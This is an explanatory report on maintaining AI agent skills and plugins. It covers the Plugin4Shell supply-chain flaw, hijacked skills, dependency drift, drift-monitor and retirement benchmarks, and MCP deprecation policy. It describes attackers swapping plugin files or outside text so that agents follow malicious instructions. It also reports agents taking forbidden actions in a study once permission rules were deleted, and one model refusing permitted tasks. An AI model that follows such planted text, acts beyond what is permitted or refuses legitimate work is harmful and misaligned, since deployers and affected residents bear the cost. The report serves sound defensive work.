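In September 2026 the security company AIR disclosed a flaw, which it called Plugin4Shell, in four widely used coding agents, Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that marketplaces review a plugin once and record the hash of the reviewed commit. All four agents requested that commit, but none checked that the files they received belonged to it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could substitute other files, and the agent would still report a clean installation of the approved version. The fix is a short check after fetching the files, in which the agent compares their commit with the recorded hash and stops if the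 two differ.

Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) describes how the flaw could also affect plugins installed long before. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. When a marketplace moved its pin to a newer commit, the agent fetched the plugin again, and the substitution could happen then without any action by the user. The marketplace had pinned the plugin to a reviewed commit, but it could change that commit whenever it approved an update, and a deployer who had left automatic updates on would get the new files without choosing to. A firm that reads "pinned" in a marketplace's description should find out who can change the pinned commit.

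AIR found the flaw in May, built working demonstrations against all four products and informed their makers in June. The responses differed:

| Product | Response by late September 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft had released no fix |
| Gemini CLI | Google will not fix it, because it is retiring the product |

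GitHub replied that its platform already blocks the kind of repository change the attack depends on. According to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, the researchers answered that Copilot also accepts plugins from repositories hosted elsewhere. The block GitHub describes therefore covers only plugins hosted on GitHub, and a firm that uses Copilot could reduce its exposure by installing only those. Google directs Gemini CLI's users to its newer agent, Antigravity, which lacks the plugin pinning system that the attack exploits.

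AIR sells a marketplace and a filter, and says that companies using them were not affected. That commercial interest is a reason to treat its broader claims with some care, but two vendors shipped fixes after its disclosure, which is good evidence that the flaw was real. The host agent's version now matters to the deployer as well as the skill's, because a pin that is a reliable record in a current Claude Code is unreliable in a copy from before the fix.

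### Text outside the pin

Even a pin that the host agent verifies leaves out any web page that the instructions tell the agent to read.

In June 2026, AIR tested how an approved package could later turn malicious. The reviewed text relied on outside content, which later changed. A hash of the reviewed files would have matched before and after, because the change was outside those files. Help Net Security reports that AIR's plugin spread to more than 26,000 agents before it was removed.

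The 26,000 figure counts agents, and one developer may run several. An agent may also have a plugin installed for months without loading it. The figure is evidence of how far an unfamiliar publisher's plugin can spread, but it doesn't show that 26,000 people were harmed or that 26,000 agents would have obeyed the changed text.

If the invoice skill relies on guidance from the tax office's website, its publisher could copy that guidance into the skill's folder. The hash would then cover the copy, but the copy would go out of date at the next budget. The publisher could instead record a hash of the web page at review and have the host agent stop when the page no longer matches. This would suit a page that changes once a year, but it would stop the agent every day if the page displays today's date.

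### A harmful update with a correct number

Pinning delays an update until someone accepts it, so the firm still has to judge whether the update is safe. In August 2026 Zenity, another security company, reported clones that turned malicious in an update. Such a clone can pass an honest review at first because it contains nothing harmful yet. The later, malicious release has a new number, a correct hash and, if the publisher signs its work, a valid signature. A firm would be safe if it stayed on the early version, but not if it moved its pin without reading the changes.

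A trusted skill can also come under someone else's control. In research it calls SkillJacking, AIR found 925 skills in active use that outsiders had hijacked from their original maintainers, and estimated that these skills reached 134,000 agents. As with the plugin test, this figure counts the agents where the skills were installed. It doesn't measure how many people used those agents or how many of the skills did any damage.

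In both cases, the difference between two releases is more informative than either release alone. A reviewer who opens version 1.4.0 of the invoice skill sees several pages of plausible instructions. Comparing it with the previous release shows that 1.4.0 adds one script and a request to contact an unfamiliar server, so the reviewer has much less to read and can ask why the skill needs that server.

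### The price of staying put

Pins also block repairs. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) reports a test involving MCP servers, on which many skills depend. The test shows that pinning properly is difficult and has a downside.

James Lagermann of Corelight, a network-security company, examined a workstation in the company's lab that was configured to run one fixed release of an MCP server. Over five weeks, that release ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, and 23 of the server's 69 packages changed versions, including those for encryption and login tokens. The program that started the server rebuilt it every few days and fetched the then-current versions of the underlying packages. It skipped the project's lockfile, which had a hash for each package.

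So the version number stayed correct while a third of the code beneath it changed. The consequences could be serious because the workstation's servers had access to 11 management systems, including the firewall. Corelight then examined 35 servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab, and found the same weakness in the recommended installation steps for 23 of them. The sample was small and unsystematic. Lagermann added that every administrator he had spoken to used at least one such server, which is anecdotal but plausible given how common the installation method is.

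Corelight also froze five servers completely. It fixed each to a commit, installed it once from a lockfile with hashes, and turned off update checks. Over two weeks the five servers started 457 times, and the list of packages always matched the one from the day of installation, so full pinning evidently works. But when the team froze one of the servers, 40 of its packages were already out of date, including some that were important for security. If an attacker had known of a flaw in one of those packages, it would have stayed exploitable for as long as the server was frozen.

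Lagermann recommends updating when a server's maintainers advise it. He checks the servers he maintains for known vulnerabilities every night and updates any affected server the next morning. Software can do most of that work for ordinary packages, but a person has to read the publisher's changes to the prose in a skill.

Whether to pin a skill or update it quickly depends on what the skill contains. An invoice skill made only of instructions has no encryption library to become outdated, so the firm loses little by pinning it for a month while someone reads the next release. A skill with a script that opens PDFs from strangers needs security fixes quickly. Waiting a few days before installing routine updates is a reasonable compromise, since hijacked releases may stay online for only minutes or hours. The firm would want an exception for urgent fixes, but an attacker could label a harmful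 release as urgent.

### What a fuller record would hold

A version number would be more useful with a record of what it refers to. For a new release of the invoice skill, the record might look like this:

| Entry | Example for version 1.4.0 | What the firm could learn from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content hash | One value for the whole folder, scripts included | Whether its copy is the one it reviewed |
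| Dependencies | The PDF library's exact version and hash; a hash of the accounting server's list of tools | Whether something beneath the skill has changed |
| Outside resources | The tax office's guidance page, with the date and hash at review | Which text can change without a release |
| Permission changes | Now contacts the tax office's website | Whether the skill can reach anything new |
| Description and instruction changes | Asks a human above five percent, previously two | Which acceptance tests to run again |
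| Models tested | Model, host agent version, test results | Whether the results apply to its own agent |

With such a record, the dispute over whether to call the release 2.3.2 or 3.0.0 matters much less. The maker of the accounting server could choose either number, and the firm would still see that a description had changed. The number could go back to serving as a short name for one release, which it does well.

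The six entries have to come from different sources. Software can compute the hash, list the declared packages and show every altered sentence. The publisher has to name the outside pages and explain new permissions. Only the deployer knows which model it runs, so the deployer's test results belong in a separate part of the record. They should be stored outside the skill's folder, so that a new test doesn't change the content hash.

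Getting anyone to keep such records is harder. In Gao and colleagues' sample, each optional field in the Agent Skills specification appeared in only about 3 to 16 percent of skills, so a longer list of optional fields would probably stay mostly empty. The MCP Registry rejects any publication without a version string, and nearly all its publishers used the recommended form. Servers and skills have different authors, so the comparison is loose, but it supports asking for the record at publication. A registry could compute the hash and the list of altered sentences at each upload, without any extra work from the skill's author.

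## How to tell that a skill should be repaired or retired

A record made at each upload can't help when a skill becomes wrong without anyone uploading anything. At some point the firm has to decide whether someone should repair its invoice skill or whether to retire it, meaning to take it out of use. Three conditions can look alike from outside but call for different actions:

- The skill is out of date. The accounting software has renamed the tool that saves bills, so the instructions no longer fit, and someone should repair them.
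- The model no longer needs the skill. A newer model matches orders and checks the tax correctly without any instructions, so the firm can retire the skill for that model.
- The skill never worked. The agent gets credit notes wrong with the skill and without it, so someone should rewrite the skill or find a better one.

Owners seem to polish a skill soon after writing it and then rarely go back to check it. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) traced 84,200 skills through their GitHub histories and found that 58.5 percent had fewer than five changes after their creation, and that 83.1 percent of changes followed the previous one within a week. The sample excluded files with three or fewer commits, so these figures probably understate neglect.

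### Checking what a skill takes for granted

Drift occurs when a change in the environment makes an unchanged skill wrong. A monitor that watched every web address, version number and setting mentioned in a skill would raise many false alarms. Suppose the invoice skill's installation command requests version 4.1 of a PDF library, and a comment records that the author tested the skill with that version. If the library's publisher withdraws version 4.1, the command fails, but the comment does no harm.

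Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, built a monitor around this distinction. They call it SkillGuard, though it has no connection with Pan and colleagues' permission system of the same name. It extracts an environment contract, which lists the outside conditions a skill relies on. Each entry is a record

$$c_i = (t_i, r_i, v_i, e_i),$$

where $t_i$ is the type of assumption, $r_i$ its role, $v_i$ the value to check and $e_i$ the passage it came from. The role is "operational" if the skill depends on the value and "incidental" if it doesn't. The installation command would yield an operational record with the value 4.1, and the comment an incidental one.

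The monitor works in four steps:

1. A pattern-matching program collects explicit mentions, such as addresses, version numbers and environment variables.
2. A language model adds assumptions that the patterns miss, such as the fields the skill expects in a reply, and assigns each record a role. A skill typically yields 15 to 40 records.
3. SkillGuard discards the incidental records and compares the rest with a list of known changes. It reports a violation when a record matches the old value of a change of a compatible type. If it has no such list, it consults live sources, such as package registries and the addresses themselves.
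4. To repair the skill, a model receives the failed record and drafts two corrections. SkillGuard accepts the first draft that contains the new value and no longer contains the old one.

### What DriftBench measured

Fan and colleagues tested the monitor on DriftBench, a benchmark they built from 49 software-engineering skills. It has 880 cases, each pairing a skill with a possible change. A model drafted 174 of the changes, which the researchers checked with a model from another family and with evidence from package registries. Another 107 are real changes from registries and changelogs. The remaining 599 cases should not raise an alarm. In 49 of these nothing changed, in 300 only the formatting changed, and in 250 a value changed without affecting the skill, as in the comment about version 4.1. People rechecked a fifth of the cases and corrected details in 14, but did not change whether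 any case counted as drift.

With its best model, SkillGuard found 76 percent of the known changes and raised no false alarms on the 599 controls. With the other four models, it also raised no false alarms but found only 24 to 62 percent of the changes. A monitor that checked every value regardless of its role found 30 percent and raised false alarms in 40 percent of unaffected cases. A simpler method, in which a model extracted the assumptions in a single pass, also avoided false alarms but found only 45 percent of the changes.

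Fan and colleagues define eight types of drift. For each type, the table gives the best model's results and an example for the invoice skill.

| Drift type | Example for the invoice skill | Found | Repaired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| URL change | The tax office moves its guidance page | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Version bump | The installation command names an old release | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| API migration | A new call for saving bills replaces the old one | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
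| Dependency update | The PDF library starts to need a newer version of another library | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Configuration change | The setting for the default currency gets a new name | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Deprecation | The order search still works, but its maker plans to end it | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Authentication change | The accounts stop accepting passwords and require short-lived tokens | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
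| Schema change | The field for the amount splits into net and tax | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The "found" column adds up to 32 of 42, or 76 percent, so the headline figure apparently rests on only 42 of the benchmark's 281 changes. SkillGuard repaired 25 of the 32 skills it flagged, or 60 percent of the 42. It did best when the repair only had to replace one value with another. It repaired none of the cases that involved a move from passwords to tokens, which requires new steps.

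Repairs succeeded much more often when the repairing model was told what had changed. When it was told only that the skill was stale, 2 of 20 repairs succeeded. With a plain description of the change, 12 of 20 succeeded, and with the failed record, 25 of 32 did, though the difference between these last two results could be due to chance. A repair counted as successful as long as the new value had replaced the old one. A repaired invoice skill could therefore name the right tool and still give it the wrong inputs, so the firm should rerun its acceptance tests after any repair.

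A scan of 49 real skills, without a list of known changes, gives a better idea of what a deployer could expect. Before running the monitor, Fan and colleagues recorded which skills had drifted. SkillGuard flagged 12 of the 22 drifted skills and two of the 27 others. A later review judged that those two had also drifted, but one change was only a redirected documentation page, a kind of change the researchers elsewhere say may be harmless. They sensibly kept the more cautious precision figure of 86 percent, counting 12 of the 14 alarms as correct.

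An alarm from such a monitor is therefore good evidence that a skill needs attention, but a skill that raises no alarm may still be out of date, since SkillGuard missed 10 of the 22. Some drift also leaves no trace in the sources SkillGuard consults. If the tax office publishes a new rate at the same address, the address still responds normally even though the old rate copied into the skill is now wrong.

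### Skills that go stale in silence

A stale skill often causes no error message. Duan, Shi and colleagues (2026) call this silent staleness in *Repo2Skill-Evo*. One of their examples is a skill for Flask, a Python toolkit for building web applications. Flask 2.3.0 removed support for the `FLASK_ENV` variable, which programmers had used to mark an application as being in development or in production. The skill still described the variable in a table, in its instructions and in a script. A script can still set the variable without causing an error, but the new version of Flask ignores it.

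An agent may not notice that a skill has failed, because many skills don't include steps for checking the result. In Huang, Cao and colleagues' sample, only 35.2 percent of skills included such steps, and 49.6 percent included instructions for recovering from a failure.

Duan and colleagues tested whether agents could update such skills. They took 105 releases of 57 software projects and prepared a set of skills for the version before each release. People marked every line that the new release had made wrong, a total of 12,217 lines, with a median of 92 per release. An agent received the old skills and the official list of code changes, and had to correct the stale lines without changing the rest. Because the researchers chose releases that made skills stale, the benchmark measures how well agents repair stale skills, not how often skills go stale.

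Let $G$ be the set of stale lines and $R$ the set of old lines the agent deleted or revised. The score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|G \cap R|}{|G| + |R|}.$$

If 100 lines are stale and the agent changes 120 lines, 75 of them stale, it has found 75 percent of the stale lines but also changed 45 valid ones. Its score is $150/220$, or about 68 percent, which is close to the best result in the study, 69.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The weakest of the six models, MiniMax-M2.5, scored 29.9 percent.

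The models failed in different ways. MiniMax-M2.5 revised only 22.6 percent of the stale lines. GPT-5.4 revised the most, 74.6 percent, but changed nearly three times as many lines as it needed to. On the 20 hardest releases, telling the agents which files contained stale lines raised the average score only from 32.8 to 45.0 percent, so finding the right file was only part of the difficulty. The newest models in current studies, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5, were not among the six tested and might do better.

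The score doesn't measure whether the replacement text is right, and Duan and colleagues didn't test the updated skills on real tasks. The agents could also see the code changes, which many deployers can't. The firm, for example, can't see the changes in its supplier's accounting software. For now, an agent could reasonably draft a repair to an invoice skill, but a person should compare the draft with the old text before anyone installs it.

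Deleting the skills instead would lose a large benefit. In a smaller test on ten of the projects, GPT-5.4's work scored 5.88 out of 10 without help and 8.68 with the skills. Reading the project's source code was about as useful, at 8.64, but used more than five times as many tokens. The skills helped most on the projects where the model did worst unaided. A stale skill might also do the most damage on those projects, because the model is less able to recognize the skill's errors.

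### When the model no longer needs the skill

A skill is internalised when a given model can now do what the skill teaches without loading it. The skill then adds little, but still takes up context and needs maintenance. The natural test is to run the agent with and without the skill and retire the skill if the results are about the same, but *Beyond Gain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows why this test can mislead.

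They score each run against a list of requirements, counting only requirements that depend on information in the skill. For the invoice skill, "asks a human when the amounts differ by more than two percent" would count, but "creates a file" would not. The unaided score $U$ is the average share of these requirements the model meets without the skill, and the aided score $A$ is the same average with it. The gain is $A - U$, much like the utility Cheng and colleagues measured.

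A published rule for curating skill libraries retires a skill when the gain is close to zero:

$$|A - U| < 0.10.$$

Wang and colleagues propose looking at the unaided score alone and retiring a skill when

$$U \geq 0.8.$$

Four invented readings for the invoice skill show how the rules differ.

| A | U | Gain | What it means | Gain rule | Unaided-score rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
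| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | The skill works | Keep | Keep |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | The model can do the task alone | Retire | Retire |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | The model fails with or without the skill | Retire | Keep |
| 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.15 | The model is good alone and slightly better with the skill | Keep | Retire |

The readings (1, 1) and (0.1, 0.1) both show zero gain but need opposite decisions. With (1, 1), the firm loses nothing by retiring the skill. With (0.1, 0.1), the firm still has no working method for its invoices, and retiring the skill would wrongly suggest that the model had learned one. Wang and colleagues call the second case "uncovered". They prove that any measure that is always zero when the two success rates are equal must treat both cases alike. Repeating the task doesn't help, because more runs only confirm the zero gain.

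As the last row shows, the unaided-score rule may retire a skill that still helps a little. Whether that matters depends on the work. A firm might accept slightly worse meeting notes but not slightly worse tax checks.

### How the two rules performed

Wang and colleagues drew 3,000 skills at random from a public collection and had a model write a task for each. They dropped tasks that were too easy or impossible, and skills without complete runs, which left 1,251 skills. Four open-weight models, which anyone can download, attempted the tasks with and without the skills. For the main analysis, the researchers tested Qwen3.6-27B on 844 skills whose tasks passed a further check.

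For that model, 271 skills were internalised (both scores at least 0.7), 198 clearly worked, and 73 were uncovered (both scores below 0.4). Most of the others fell between these thresholds, so a deployer should expect many skills to fit none of these categories.

The gain rule retired 42 of the 73 uncovered skills, or 57.5 percent. With each of the other three models tested, it retired between 58.9 and 65.4 percent. The unaided-score rule could not retire any, because an uncovered skill by definition has an unaided score below 0.4. A fairer comparison uses one task to decide whether to retire a skill and a different task to establish the skill's condition. In that comparison, the gain rule retired 45 percent of uncovered skills and the unaided-score rule retired 14 percent. These figures come from only 29 decisions, and the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 7 to 52 percentage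 points. The unaided-score rule is probably better at sparing uncovered skills, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

The rules also differ in how consistently they judge the same skill on different tasks. Across two tasks, Cohen's kappa was 0.42 for the unaided-score rule and 0.23 for the gain rule, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Neither is high enough for a firm to retire an important skill after one task.

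A fair objection to this comparison is that Wang and colleagues applied the gain rule to only one task per skill. Its inventors meant it to average over many tasks from where the skills are used, and to split skills whose effects vary widely before retiring any. The splitting step can't be done with one task per skill.

Adding a condition to the gain rule, that the aided score must also be at least 0.7 before a skill is retired, removes most of the problem too. The modified rule retires none of the uncovered skills in the main analysis and 7 percent of them in the two-task test. Its verdicts agree across tasks at least as well as those of the unaided-score rule, with a kappa of 0.47. It needs runs both with and without the skill, but it keeps most skills that still help, so a cautious deployer could reasonably prefer it. How well the model performs matters, not only the difference between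 two scores.

Wang and colleagues also deleted skills from SkillsBench tasks to see how each rule would affect performance. The unaided-score rule retired 18 of the 59 skills they could assess, and average performance didn't measurably change. A strict form of the gain rule, which counted a run as successful only if it met every requirement, retired 31. For 28 of those, no run had fully succeeded with or without the skill. Deleting these 31 didn't measurably lower average performance either, though deleting every skill lowered it by 19.1 points. So the benchmark doesn't show that choosing the wrong rule hurts performance. The objections to the gain rule are instead about which skills it retires and how unstable its decisions are.

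### Tasks that are too easy

If a model scores high without the skill, it may have already learned what the skill teaches, or the task may never have required that knowledge. For example, if every test invoice exactly matches its order, a model can score perfectly without knowing the two-percent rule.

Wang and colleagues therefore add a validity gate. They trust a high unaided score only if at least one other model does better on the same task with the skill than without it. For a set of other models $W$, the condition is

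$$\max_{w \in W} (A_w - U_w) > 0.1.$$

If a skill improves another model's performance, it evidently contains something useful for the task. Of all the scored tasks, 72.4 percent passed this test, but only 52.6 percent of tasks with unaided scores of at least 0.8 did. Nearly half of the skills that appeared to be internalised therefore lacked good evidence.

The gate doesn't check each requirement. One skill in the study taught programmers to avoid a certain loose type in TypeScript, but the model already avoided it without the skill. In the approved tasks, all four models met the same 10% of requirements on every run without the skill. Such requirements raise the unaided score without showing that the model has learned anything about the skill's subject.

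Results also varied more between tasks than between repeated runs of the same task. Wang and colleagues estimate that running three tasks once each would misclassify 11.4 percent of skills, while running one task three times would misclassify 16.1 percent. They advise adding two tasks when the unaided score is within 0.2 of the threshold. To decide whether to retire a skill, the firm should therefore test it on different invoices before repeating runs on the same one. It would still need repeated runs to catch an agent that occasionally skips an approval.

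### Why verdicts differ by model

With the same tasks and threshold, any two of the four models received different verdicts on 14 to 23 percent of skills. For 37 percent of skills, at least one model no longer needed the skill while another still did. Rerunning a single model changed its verdict on only 5 to 9 percent of skills, so chance explains little of the disagreement between models.

Overall model strength accounted for 0.4 percent of the variation in unaided scores, while how particular skills matched particular models accounted for 15 percent. One model may know the accounting software's commands but be weak on tax, while another may be strong on tax but weak on the commands. A stronger model's results therefore don't show how a weaker one will do.

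This matters most for registries. Depending on the rule, 19 to 32 percent of the skills it would retire for one model clearly worked for another. Deleting them would harm the other model's users, so a registry should keep each skill and record which model the verdict applies to. Checking a new model takes less work than starting over, because the tasks already exist and the new model only needs to attempt them without the skill. Wang and colleagues put the reduction at 61 percent.

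### Model-written tasks and a single judge

The model DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote all the tasks in the main study from the skills' text. These tasks may differ from what users ask for, and a mistake in a skill could reappear in its task as a requirement. Scores correlated at 0.549 between tasks the model wrote in the same batch, but at only 0.285 between tasks from different batches.

The researchers had also dropped tasks that were easy for Qwen3.6-27B, which probably removed many internalised skills. When they wrote new tasks for 115 of the dropped skills without this filter, the model reached the retirement threshold on 69.6 percent of them, compared with 40.4 percent of the skills they had kept. An ordinary library may therefore contain more skills that its model does not need than the main figures suggest.

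Qwen3.6-27B was both the main model under test and the only judge in the main analysis. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 444 of the same runs, the two judges agreed on 91.4 percent of retirement verdicts and disagreed about equally in both directions. This is some evidence against favouritism, but both judges could be too lenient. Claude Opus 5.5 rechecked 99 marks near the threshold and found that 9 percent of the full marks it could assess had no support in the evidence. Wang and colleagues estimate that this raised unaided scores near the threshold by about 0.1, so a reported 0.8 may actually be 0.7.

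A firm can avoid some of these problems by testing the skill with its own invoices and a script that compares the draft bills with known answers. It would still have to choose invoices that cover the skill's less common rules.

### Rules that a capable model still needs

A skill often contains instructions for doing a task and rules about when the agent may do it. A better model may make the instructions unnecessary, but the agent will still need the rules because they record what the firm permits.

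In *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents*, Zhan, Ma and Haddadi (2026) tested what happens when maintainers confuse repairing a skill with retiring it. They used 12 skills for actions such as unlocking doors and streaming from cameras. For each of four models, a program deleted every clause whose removal didn't reduce success on permitted tasks. The program removed at least 94.5 percent of the clauses, and the agents still completed permitted tasks about as well as before.

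Then the researchers repeated each request with one fact changed, so that the action was no longer permitted. In the camera example, a resident had not consented. With the shortened skills, the agents carried out 265 forbidden actions in 432 trials, compared with 38 using the full skills. The forbidden actions involved all 12 skills. The maintenance tests had not revealed the problem because everyone in them had already given consent.

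Zhan and colleagues propose approving a deletion only if both success on permitted tasks falls by no more than 10 percentage points and no forbidden actions occur in the tests.

Putting the permission rules back into the skill's text reduced the forbidden actions to 29, of which 28 came from one model. A separate program that checked each action before it happened reduced them to zero. But when only the program contained the rules, GPT-5.6 completed just 27 of 36 permitted tasks, down from 34, mostly because it refused to try. Using the program and also explaining the agent's responsibilities in the text satisfied both conditions for all four models, although GPT-5.6 would have failed with one more refusal. Apart from a small check with a real camera, these results come from simulated devices, so they don't establish how often a shortened skill would cause trouble in a home or office.

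The unaided score carries the same danger because it is an average. Suppose a test of the invoice skill has ten requirements, and the model meets nine but never asks a human about a discrepancy. Its score is 0.9, so the retirement rule would remove the skill along with its instruction to ask. Wang and colleagues recognise that averaging can hide missing content and suggest a high threshold. A threshold of 0.95 would catch this case, but it would miss the same failure in a test with thirty requirements, where the score would be about 0.97. The firm should test the approval rule separately and, where possible, have the host agent enforce it even after the skill is retired.

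### Libraries that only grow

A collection of skills can get worse even when no single skill goes out of date. In library drift, agents keep adding skills from their own experience until the useful ones become hard to find. The firm's agent might end up with six invoice skills, each written after a different difficult invoice. Jiang and colleagues warn that such libraries build up "skill debt" when nobody checks what goes in. Li observes that as a library grows, choosing the right skill becomes harder than storing it.

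Someone therefore has to decide which skills to retire. One rule that Wang and colleagues list retires a skill only after 100 trials, and only if its record in use is clearly negative. Requiring that many trials prevents a skill from being retired because of a few unlucky runs, but a small firm might take months to collect them for a skill it seldom uses.

*Selm* (2026) limits the number of active skills and accepts a change only if the whole library then performs better on test tasks. It moves failed skills to a "graveyard" and blocks new skills that have the same names. Since the block depends on names, the same bad advice might return under a different name. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares content instead, and rejects a new skill if it closely resembles an active skill or one that was removed as harmful.

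This second system, which manages skills while a model is still training, also treats harmful and internalised skills differently. It permanently excludes a skill once even an optimistic estimate of its usefulness falls below zero, but an internalised skill can return if the model forgets what it learned. A library that labelled both kinds only as "retired" would lose this distinction.

### From evidence to action

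The firm should look for drift before it compares scores, because an out-of-date skill can score as low as one that never worked. It can also mislead a model that would have done well without it. In the table, scores of 0.7 or above are high and scores below 0.4 are low, following Wang and colleagues.

| Evidence | Likely condition | Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An address, tool, field or rule the skill depends on has changed | Out of date | Repair the affected lines and rerun the acceptance tests |
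| A high, U low | The skill works | Keep it |
| A high, U at least 0.8 on several tasks, and another model gains from the skill | Internalised by this model | Retire it for this model only, and keep its permission rules in force |
| U high, but no other model gains from the skill | Unknown, because the task may be too easy | Keep the skill and write a harder task |
| U within 0.2 of the threshold | Uncertain | Test on at least two more tasks |
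| A and U both low, with no sign of drift | Doesn't work for this model | Rewrite or replace it, and don't record it as internalised |
| A clearly lower than U | Harmful to this model | Stop loading it while someone finds the cause |
| The agent takes a forbidden action once the skill is gone | A permission rule is missing | Restore the rule, whatever the scores, and enforce it in the host agent |

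A mistaken retirement is hard to notice because once a skill stops loading, everyday work produces no new evidence about it. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend "soft" retirement, which the library can reverse. The firm would keep the invoice skill's files and test results, and repeat the unaided test whenever it changed models.

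## How a skill is withdrawn

To retire its own copy of the invoice skill, the firm only has to change a setting. A publisher who wants to withdraw the skill from everyone has less control, because the copies sit on other people's machines. "Withdrawing" can mean any of three acts:

| Act | What happens | New installations | Installed copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deprecation | The publisher or registry advises against using the skill | Still work, perhaps with a warning | Keep working |
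| Removal | The registry stops serving the skill | Fail | Keep working |
| Recall | Host agents disable the skill | Fail if the host checks first | Stop working |

An outdated skill should usually be deprecated, which gives people time to move to something else, but a skill that steals passwords should be removed and recalled immediately.

### MCP's rules for its own features

In 2026 the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol adopted a detailed deprecation procedure, SEP-2596. Until then they had improvised, removing a feature for sending requests in batches less than three months after adding it, but labelling an older way of connecting to servers "deprecated" without setting a removal date.

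Under Model Context Protocol's *Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy*, every feature is now Active, Deprecated or Removed. Withdrawal works like this:

1. **Proposal.** A contributor proposes the deprecation and gives a reason, such as a better replacement or very low use. The proposal must document a migration path, meaning a way for users to move to something else, or state that they don't need one. Any replacement must be in the specification by the time the deprecation takes effect.
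2. **Notice.** The feature becomes Deprecated when the next revision of the specification comes out, and at least twelve months must pass from that day. If the revision appears in June 2027, the feature can disappear in the first revision released in or after June 2028.
3. **Warnings.** The leading official programming libraries must mark the feature as deprecated and should warn developers whose programs use it. A single page lists every deprecated feature with its migration path and earliest removal.
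4. **Removal.** After the notice period, the core maintainers decide whether to remove the feature. They can also leave it deprecated for longer.

The maintainers can shorten the notice period for an active security risk only if someone has published an advisory or documented real attacks, and only if there is no way to reduce the risk while keeping the feature. Even then, users get at least ninety days' notice.

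Ninety days would be far too long to leave a password-stealing skill running. That period is more reasonable for a protocol feature, because removing one can break legitimate programs that rely on it. Deleting a feature from the specification also doesn't disable it, since libraries may keep supporting it.

SEP-2596 acknowledges that the warnings will miss some developers. Those who don't use an official library and don't read the list of changes won't get any. Others may update so rarely that they jump from a library version released before the deprecation to one released after the removal.

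The policy's larger limitation is that it covers the protocol's own messages, connection methods and other features, but not the tools and skills that others publish. The maker of the firm's accounting software could delete `find_open_order` without notice and still comply. The services around MCP also set their own shutdown dates. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud API Registry release notes* (2026), Google deprecated MCP support in that registry on April 30 and set the shutdown for July 30, which gave users 91 days.

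### What a registry can record

The public MCP Registry labels each server as active, deprecated or deleted, according to Glama's *Official MCP Registry Server.json Requirements*. A change to the registry's code, mirrored on GitCode, lets a publisher set the status for one version or all of them and add a message of up to 500 characters. Stacklok's *Registry Server API reference* also lists a field for the date of the last status change.

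These fields don't include an end date, a structured link to a successor or a label for a single tool. Suppose the accounting company wants to replace `search_orders` but keep the rest of its server. It can deprecate the whole server, which would wrongly suggest that customers should leave, or explain the change in the message, which an installer can't reliably act on. It could also put an end date in the four kilobytes the registry allows for its own metadata, but other programs wouldn't be written to look for it.

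Few publishers use even the existing deprecation status, which Lane found on only about 1.5 percent of servers in the registry, or roughly 300. Of 369 repositories in which companies published their own MCP servers, only one had a README that mentioned a sunset, or planned end. The registry was less than a year old when he counted, so many servers may not have been ready to retire. Publishers who lose interest in a server are also unlikely to come back and change its label.

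The word "deleted" is misleading too. Under the registry's moderation policy, a deleted server's metadata normally remains readable, and other catalogues that copy the registry may then drop the server. The registry recommends, but doesn't require, that they keep each status up to date. Security vulnerabilities alone aren't grounds for the registry to remove a server. In the private registry described in MLflow's *Manage Versions and Aliases*, "deleted" means a version is no longer available, so a deployer has to check how each registry defines the word.

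### Whether people respond to a notice

Package registries have much more experience with deprecation. On npm, a publisher can attach a deprecation message to a release or a whole package. npm shows the message during installation but still installs the package. PyPI, the main registry for Python, lets publishers "yank" a release. Installers then skip it unless someone asks for that exact version, so a project pinned to it can still install it.

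Many npm packages still depend on deprecated releases. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges* (2024) cites a study in which only 3.7 percent of packages had a deprecated release, but 27 percent of packages with dependencies depended directly on one. The share was 54 percent when indirect dependencies were included. These figures don't show how many maintainers saw the deprecation notice and chose to wait.

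In a survey reported in *An Empirical Study on Package-Level Deprecation in Python Ecosystem* (2024), two-thirds of the users of deprecated packages didn't know the packages were deprecated. Developers often hadn't announced it. Over half of the surveyed developers of inactive packages considered their packages deprecated, but the researchers could identify only about 1 percent of inactive packages as deprecated.

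Notices also need to give a reason, because a firm would respond differently to a skill that has been renamed than to one that leaks bank details. Publishers on npm use the deprecation label for renamed and merged packages as well as abandoned ones. *Towards Using Package Centrality Trend to Identify Packages in Decline* (2021) checked 1,000 prominent packages with the label and counted only 556 as real deprecations.

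In Rust's package registry, withdrawing a release can break projects that depend on it. Yanking is stricter there than on PyPI, because only projects that already have the release in a lockfile can keep using it. *An Empirical Study of Yanked Releases in the Rust Package Registry* (Li, Bezemer and Cogo, 2022) found 4,158 releases that no longer worked because the registry's installer could not find an acceptable version of some dependency. Maintainers explained why they had yanked a release in only 5.3 percent of packages.

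Notices about skills would probably get an even weaker response than notices about packages. Programmers reinstall packages whenever they set up a new machine or an automated build, and can see a warning each time. The firm copied its invoice skill only once, so the host agent would have to look up the skill's current status and show the notice when it loads the skill.

### Deprecation after failed checks

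A marketplace can withdraw a broken skill without waiting for its publisher to admit the fault. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (Tham, Garcia and Hahn, 2026) describes Unbrowse, which learns how websites fetch their data and packages that knowledge as skills, so agents can request the data directly instead of clicking through pages.

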